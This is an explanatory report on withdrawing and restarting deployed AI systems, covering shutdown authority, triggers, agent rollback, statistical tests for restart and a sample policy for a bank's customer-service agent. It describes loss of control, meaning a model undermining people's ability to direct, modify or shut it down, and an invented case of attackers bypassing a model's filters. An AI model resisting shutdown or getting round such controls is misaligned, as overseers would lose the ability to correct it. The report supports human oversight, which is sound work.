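Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes loss of control among the abilities it tracks. It defines this as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

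A company has to look for this ability before release, because a model that has it might defeat any later attempt to withdraw it. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, made a related pledge in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) that the company would not keep developing a system that might "run away from us". The pledge is about development and gives no conditions for withdrawing a product already in use.

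The AI Act's explanatory text addresses a similar danger. The passage that Mishcon de Reya reproduces calls for built-in limits that a system cannot override, where appropriate, and for systems that respond to their human operators.

Even a model that responds to its operators needs someone to order it to stop, but the company frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues read do not name anyone with that authority. An employee who sees a dangerous pattern on a Saturday night may therefore find that no manager has clear authority to give the order.

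### Should the operator or an independent body decide?

Operators have a better claim than regulators to make the early decision because they know the work. A pharmacy chain can find out within an hour which patients are about to run out of medicine and how many pharmacists are on shift, while a regulator would have to ask the chain. Operators can also act before anyone has written a report.

But a company that knows about a danger may not act on it. Before Cruise met its regulator, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged a woman, and Waymo turned down Austin's request to stay off the roads at school hours. An operator that pays only part of the cost of its errors also has a financial reason to delay, as the bank's figures showed. Operators can act quickly, which is a good reason to let them stop a system without permission, but not to let them alone decide to keep it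 running.

An independent body has no sales to lose by ordering a withdrawal. It can also treat companies with the same fault alike, so that a cautious operator does not lose customers to a competitor that leaves the same software on. But independence does not help much if the regulator depends on the company for its facts. The FAA kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash partly because it lacked good evidence about how pilots would respond.

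Regulators also have an incentive that could make them slow to allow a system's return. The public will blame an official who leaves a system on before a fatal accident, but few people will trace a death to a suspension that lasted too long. Regulators are not always so cautious. Washington's safety commission let automatic trains keep running on the Red Line despite the overruns. A uniform order can also do more harm in some places than in others, because one hospital may have enough staff to replace a system while another has none. Regulators can reduce that problem by setting a risk limit and letting each operator choose how to meet it.

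The arguments for each side apply to different decisions. Stopping a system requires speed and local knowledge, so the operator should be able to do it, and staff on duty should be able to stop at least their own part. Judging whether a repair is good enough takes longer, and a company losing money every day has the strongest reason to be optimistic about that decision. After serious harm, or if the company hid information, an independent body should therefore decide whether the system returns to service.

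Under this division, an operator that expects a long wait for approval to restart may hesitate to stop the system at all. Letting operators end their own short, precautionary stops would remove much of that deterrent. They would need outside approval only if somebody had suffered serious harm or the regulator had ordered the stop. Nobody has compared such arrangements across similar AI systems, so the case for this one rests on reasoning about incentives and on a small number of incidents.

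## How should a withdrawal be prepared, carried out and ended?

Once an AI system is doing harm, the people who have to stop it have little time to plan. The operator therefore has to prepare most of the withdrawal before the system goes live.

### Before the system goes live

The operator first needs triggers, which are written conditions that set off a particular response. A useful trigger has a numerical threshold, a person who receives the alarm and an action that person must take. The broker Knight Capital had warnings but no triggers on the day of its trading losses in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error in the trading software before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't review them. Knight had also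 set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but no automatic control enforced it and the monitoring screen did not display it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for AI systems that escape human control, argues that the response must match the severity of the incident. For ordinary incidents, the response should also depend on how well the operator understands the cause, because a narrow response works only if someone can tell which cases the fault affects.

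| Harm | Cause understood | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | Repair the fault and keep the system on | Check more of the system's work |
| Serious, but limited to a few people | Restrict the affected cases, or roll back if an update caused the fault | Withdraw to human operation |
| Irreversible, or growing by the minute | Remove the function that does the harm | Stop the whole system at once |

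O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown. Staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too often, and if every alarm shuts the system down, customers often lose the service needlessly.

Software should respond by itself where a person would be too slow. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), a study of automatic repairs to computer systems, proposes a score for deciding which actions need human review:

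confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Here B is how much of the system the action could affect, Bmax is the highest B among the possible actions, and r is how easy the action is to undo, from 0 to 1. Restoring an earlier configuration has an r of 0.90, and restarting a service has an r of 0.10. The software carries out any action that scores at least 0.6 and leaves the rest to people. A restart qualifies only if its B is less than about 44 per cent of Bmax.

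The values of r come from only 30 recovery records. Also, an action that is easy to undo can still be wrong. Knight's staff could have reinstalled the software they removed from seven servers, but they could not take back the trades those servers then made.

Each trigger also needs a named person with authority to act, and a deputy for nights and weekends. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line halt it. An AI system's operator could let any clerk pause the system's riskiest function but leave a full withdrawal to a manager. The manager also needs authority to pay for overtime, or the withdrawal will have to wait for someone who has it.

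The system must be designed so that it can be stopped. Carlucci and colleagues would rule out any technical or operational dependency that prevents a safe rollback or shutdown. If one appears, the operator should remove it before the system does any more work that affects safety. In practice, waiting requests should be stored outside the AI system, where staff can open them. The operator should also be able to cut the system's network connection and cancel its passwords without going through the system.

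A supplier whose contract guarantees a minimum level of service may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest including exceptions for serious incidents in the contract.

To test the fallback, the operator has to switch the system off and give staff the volume of work the plan assumes. For the bank with the customer-service agent, that means 4,000 requests a day. The agent can handle any requests staff have not reached by evening, which limits the harm to customers. A one-day exercise will not show how staff cope when they are tired, so some exercises should last a week. The bank should repeat the exercises whenever the team shrinks or the agent takes on new kinds of request, and should practise restarting the agent as well as stopping it.

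### The first hours

Staff should contain the harm before looking for its cause, because the system may keep causing harm while they search. For example, they can block one user or switch off one function immediately, but repairing the model may take weeks.

Next, before anyone changes the system, they should save the logs, the exact version of the model, its instructions and permissions, and the documents it consulted. The documents are easy to forget, but they can be the source of an error, and restoring an earlier model would not correct them. Amazon said that in one of several outages on its shopping site in March 2026, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

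Rolling back an agent is harder than rolling back ordinary software, because the agent may have a memory and unfinished tasks. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that restoring a saved state can leave an agent with a state that no longer matches the outside world, or with no record of things it has already done. If a bank restored its agent to its state from an hour earlier, for example, the agent could send the same payment twice. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers memory, tool versions and settings as well as the model.

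Some of the agent's actions need separate corrections, such as asking another bank to return a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes these corrections in the rollback, and rates rollback as the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent. If an action cannot be corrected, the operator should have restricted it before the agent went live.

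If a system has caused losses while its safeguards were too weak, Carlucci and colleagues say the operator should halt it, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm. The system should stay off until someone has validated the safeguards against the capabilities it has shown. The audit should begin on the first day, since a bank is more likely to recover a payment after two hours than after two weeks.

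### Restrict the system or stop it completely?

Knight's losses strongly support stopping everything first. They averaged about $10 million a minute while staff looked for the fault in a system that was still trading. A restriction chosen in the first minutes relies on a guess about the cause, and the harm continues if that guess is wrong. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

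A restriction can also fail because people get around it. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, attackers learn to bypass the filters on a model that can give dangerous scientific instructions. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Stopping a system completely interrupts all its work, including the part that was going well. Staff who can respond only with a full stop may also hesitate to report a problem. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead moves an agent that behaves abnormally into a limited mode, such as read-only or search-only, and isolates any suspect tool until someone has checked it. In its medical example, an agent that tries to open the records of another clinician's patients loses most of its functions but can still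 help with diagnosis.

Read-only mode is useful even when nobody knows what caused the incident, because it prevents the agent from taking actions such as sending money to the wrong person. It does not prevent the agent from giving bad advice or leaking information it can still read.

The operator should begin with a full shutdown when the harm is irreversible or growing quickly, nobody knows the cause, and the work can wait. Trading usually meets all these conditions. A restriction is better when a shutdown would itself hurt people and the operator can reliably identify every case the fault might affect. The operator should choose the narrowest restriction that is certain to cover the fault. If another error then occurs outside the restriction, the operator has misunderstood the cause and should widen the restriction without waiting for a new explanation.

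The hardest case is when the work is urgent and the system has a dangerous but unknown fault, as can happen in a hospital. The operator should then stop the system and have its staff handle only the urgent cases.

### While people do the work

Staff should start with fewer cases than they managed in the last exercise, because the incident has created extra work. They should take cases in the order of priority the operator chose beforehand, so at the bank a stolen card comes before a change of address. The operator should first contact customers whose safety depends on the service.

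If a second person checks every case, staff could complete only half as many. The bank should limit this check to actions it can't reverse, such as large payments, and assign it to someone who did not handle the request.

The operator should measure human errors from the first day, because it will later have to compare them with the system's. A small sample would catch too few errors for that comparison. In the bank's example, staff would handle 120,000 requests in 30 days and make about 16 harmful errors. A reviewer who re-checked one request in 20 would find, on average, fewer than one of these errors. The bank would learn more by having a second person check every payment and counting the mistakes that person catches.

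To make the comparison fair, reviewers should use the same definition of an error for people and for the agent, without knowing which handled each request. If staff take only the urgent requests, their error rate may look high because their work is harder, so the bank should also give them a random share of the routine requests.

### What has to happen before a restart?

Engineers should first reproduce the error on the saved copy of the system. They should then remove the suspected cause, change nothing else, and confirm that the error disappears. If they can't reproduce it, they have no direct way to tell whether a repair has worked. The repaired system should also pass cases of the same kind that the engineers did not use during the repair, because a repair can work only on the examples used to make it.

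After that, the system can run in parallel without authority, processing the same requests as staff while its answers go only into a log. Reviewers examine the requests on which the two disagree. The parallel run harms nobody, but it misses errors that staff and the system both make, and it can't show how customers would have reacted to the system's answers.

The length of the parallel run depends on how low an error rate the operator needs to show. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. An operator that sees no errors in n cases can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it for side effects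 that did not appear in a trial.

To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs 30,000 cases without an error. At the bank, where staff provide 4,000 answers a day for comparison, this takes seven and a half days.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. The operator can allow a few errors if it checks more cases:

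| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

The company has to choose one of these tests in advance, because if it starts counting again after every error, it will eventually get a clean run by luck. With a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it would have about an even chance of at least one clean run in 14 attempts.

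A clean run is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss errors. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the bank's reviewers notice only half the harmful errors, 30,000 apparently clean cases show that the rate is below 2 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000.

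The rule assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, so a change of model, customers or law can make the old count irrelevant. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can also make monitoring less reliable, because the operator tuned its monitors to the old one. Recorded errors may then fall after an update partly because the monitors no longer recognise some errors.

A clean run can also miss faults with a rare trigger. Suppose the agent always fails when two unusual conditions coincide, which happens in one request in 50,000. There is a 55 per cent chance that 30,000 requests will include no such case. Waiting longer is an inefficient way to find this fault, so engineers should create the conditions deliberately. The rule also applies separately to each group of cases. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 requests involve joint accounts, a clean run shows a failure rate below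 1 in 1,000 for those accounts.

The system should then return in stages, as when Washington's Metro restored automatic driving line by line and airlines flew each 737 MAX without passengers first. It should start with a small random share of cases and regain the ability to take irreversible actions last. Each stage needs an error limit, and the system should return to the previous stage if it exceeds that limit. The fallback team should stay in place until the last stage ends, since the operator may need it again.

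Someone other than the team that wants the system back should approve the return. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* simulates 3,000 campaigns, each with ten possible updates to an agent. When the evaluator greatly overrated the updates, a simple rule that relied on its scores led to harm in 2,997 campaigns. The result was identical with samples of 5,000 and 80,000, so more testing did not correct the evaluator's bias. A smaller bias caused no harm, and the simulation can't show how biased real teams are.

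In medicine, one body already recommends whether to restart a paused trial and another reviews the recommendation. When a participant fell ill in a Covid-19 vaccine trial, an independent safety board could recommend that the trial restart, stay paused or resume slowly with more tests. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation.

### Setting a date for review

A withdrawal needs a review date from the start, or it can continue for years after the reason for it has gone, as it did on the Metro. Amazon set a time limit on the restrictions it introduced after its March 2026 outages. For three months, engineers needed extra approvals and more documentation to change about 335 critical retail systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal note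 called this "controlled friction".

The reset restricted software changes. The role of AI in the outages is disputed. Amazon says that only one involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

A deadline pushes managers to decide whether to restart the system, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe. If the deadline passes without a decision, the system should stay off and the question should go to a more senior manager. If the system restarted automatically, a busy manager could bring back a faulty system by doing nothing.

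The review can also end in permanent retirement, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend when no repair is reliable enough. Retirement also makes sense if the measurements show that people do the work better at a cost the operator can accept. The operator should then recruit permanent staff, cancel the system's access to other software and keep its records for anyone who later challenges a decision.

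### A sample policy for the bank's agent

The bank could adopt the following triggers, using the costs and error rates from its break-even calculation.

| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 harmful errors in a day's 10,000 requests | A second person approves every payment while engineers look for a common cause | Shift supervisor |
| Engineers trace the errors to one kind of request | Staff take all requests of that kind | Shift supervisor |
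| 7 harmful errors in the first 10,000 requests since the last update, 9 in the first 20,000 or 11 in the first 30,000 | Withdrawal to human operation within an hour | Head of customer service, or a named deputy |
| The agent exposes other customers' records, or thieves have a method that works | The agent loses all access to accounts at once | Software, or any clerk |

At totals of 7, 9 and 11 errors, the bank's estimate of the error rate, which includes evidence from before the incident, passes the break-even rate. If the agent's true rate is a healthy 0.5 per 10,000, it will reach three errors in a day by chance about once every ten weeks. That many false alarms is tolerable when the response is mild. If the rate rises to 5 per 10,000, the agent will make at least three errors on about seven days in eight, but seven or more on only one day in four. The running totals detect this slower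 damage, because an agent with that error rate has almost a nine in ten chance of making at least 11 errors in its first 30,000 requests.

The rest of the policy fits on a page:

1. Twice a year, staff handle 4,000 requests a day for a week with the agent off.
2. During a withdrawal, staff deal with stolen cards and missing payments first, and a second person approves every payment.
3. The agent can return only after engineers have reproduced the fault and repaired it, and after it has made no more than 3 harmful errors in 41,000 requests in parallel with staff.
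4. It then takes 5 per cent of requests for a week and 25 per cent for another week before it takes them all. It cannot send payments until the last stage.
5. The bank's risk department approves each stage. The team that runs the agent has no vote.
6. The bank reviews the withdrawal after 30 days and again after 60. After 90 days it retires the agent, unless the board gives written reasons for waiting longer.

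The limit of 3 errors in 41,000 requests is based on the cost of staying in human operation. Once staff are back in practice, each further day costs about $38,000 in staff errors and unhandled requests, the same as 1.9 harmful errors by the agent. An agent that makes 1.9 errors per 10,000 requests has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, while one that makes 0.5 has about an 85 per cent chance. The parallel run takes a little over ten days.

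The first week of the return is meant to reveal faults that appear when the agent deals with customers directly. It is too short to measure the error rate again. At 5 per cent of requests, the agent handles 3,500, and a week without errors rules out only error rates above about 9 per 10,000.

Late complaints are the main weakness of these triggers. A customer may not notice a wrong payment until the monthly statement arrives, so a daily count based on complaints would start too low. The bank should have staff check each day's payments the next morning and add any later complaint to the total for the day the agent made the error.
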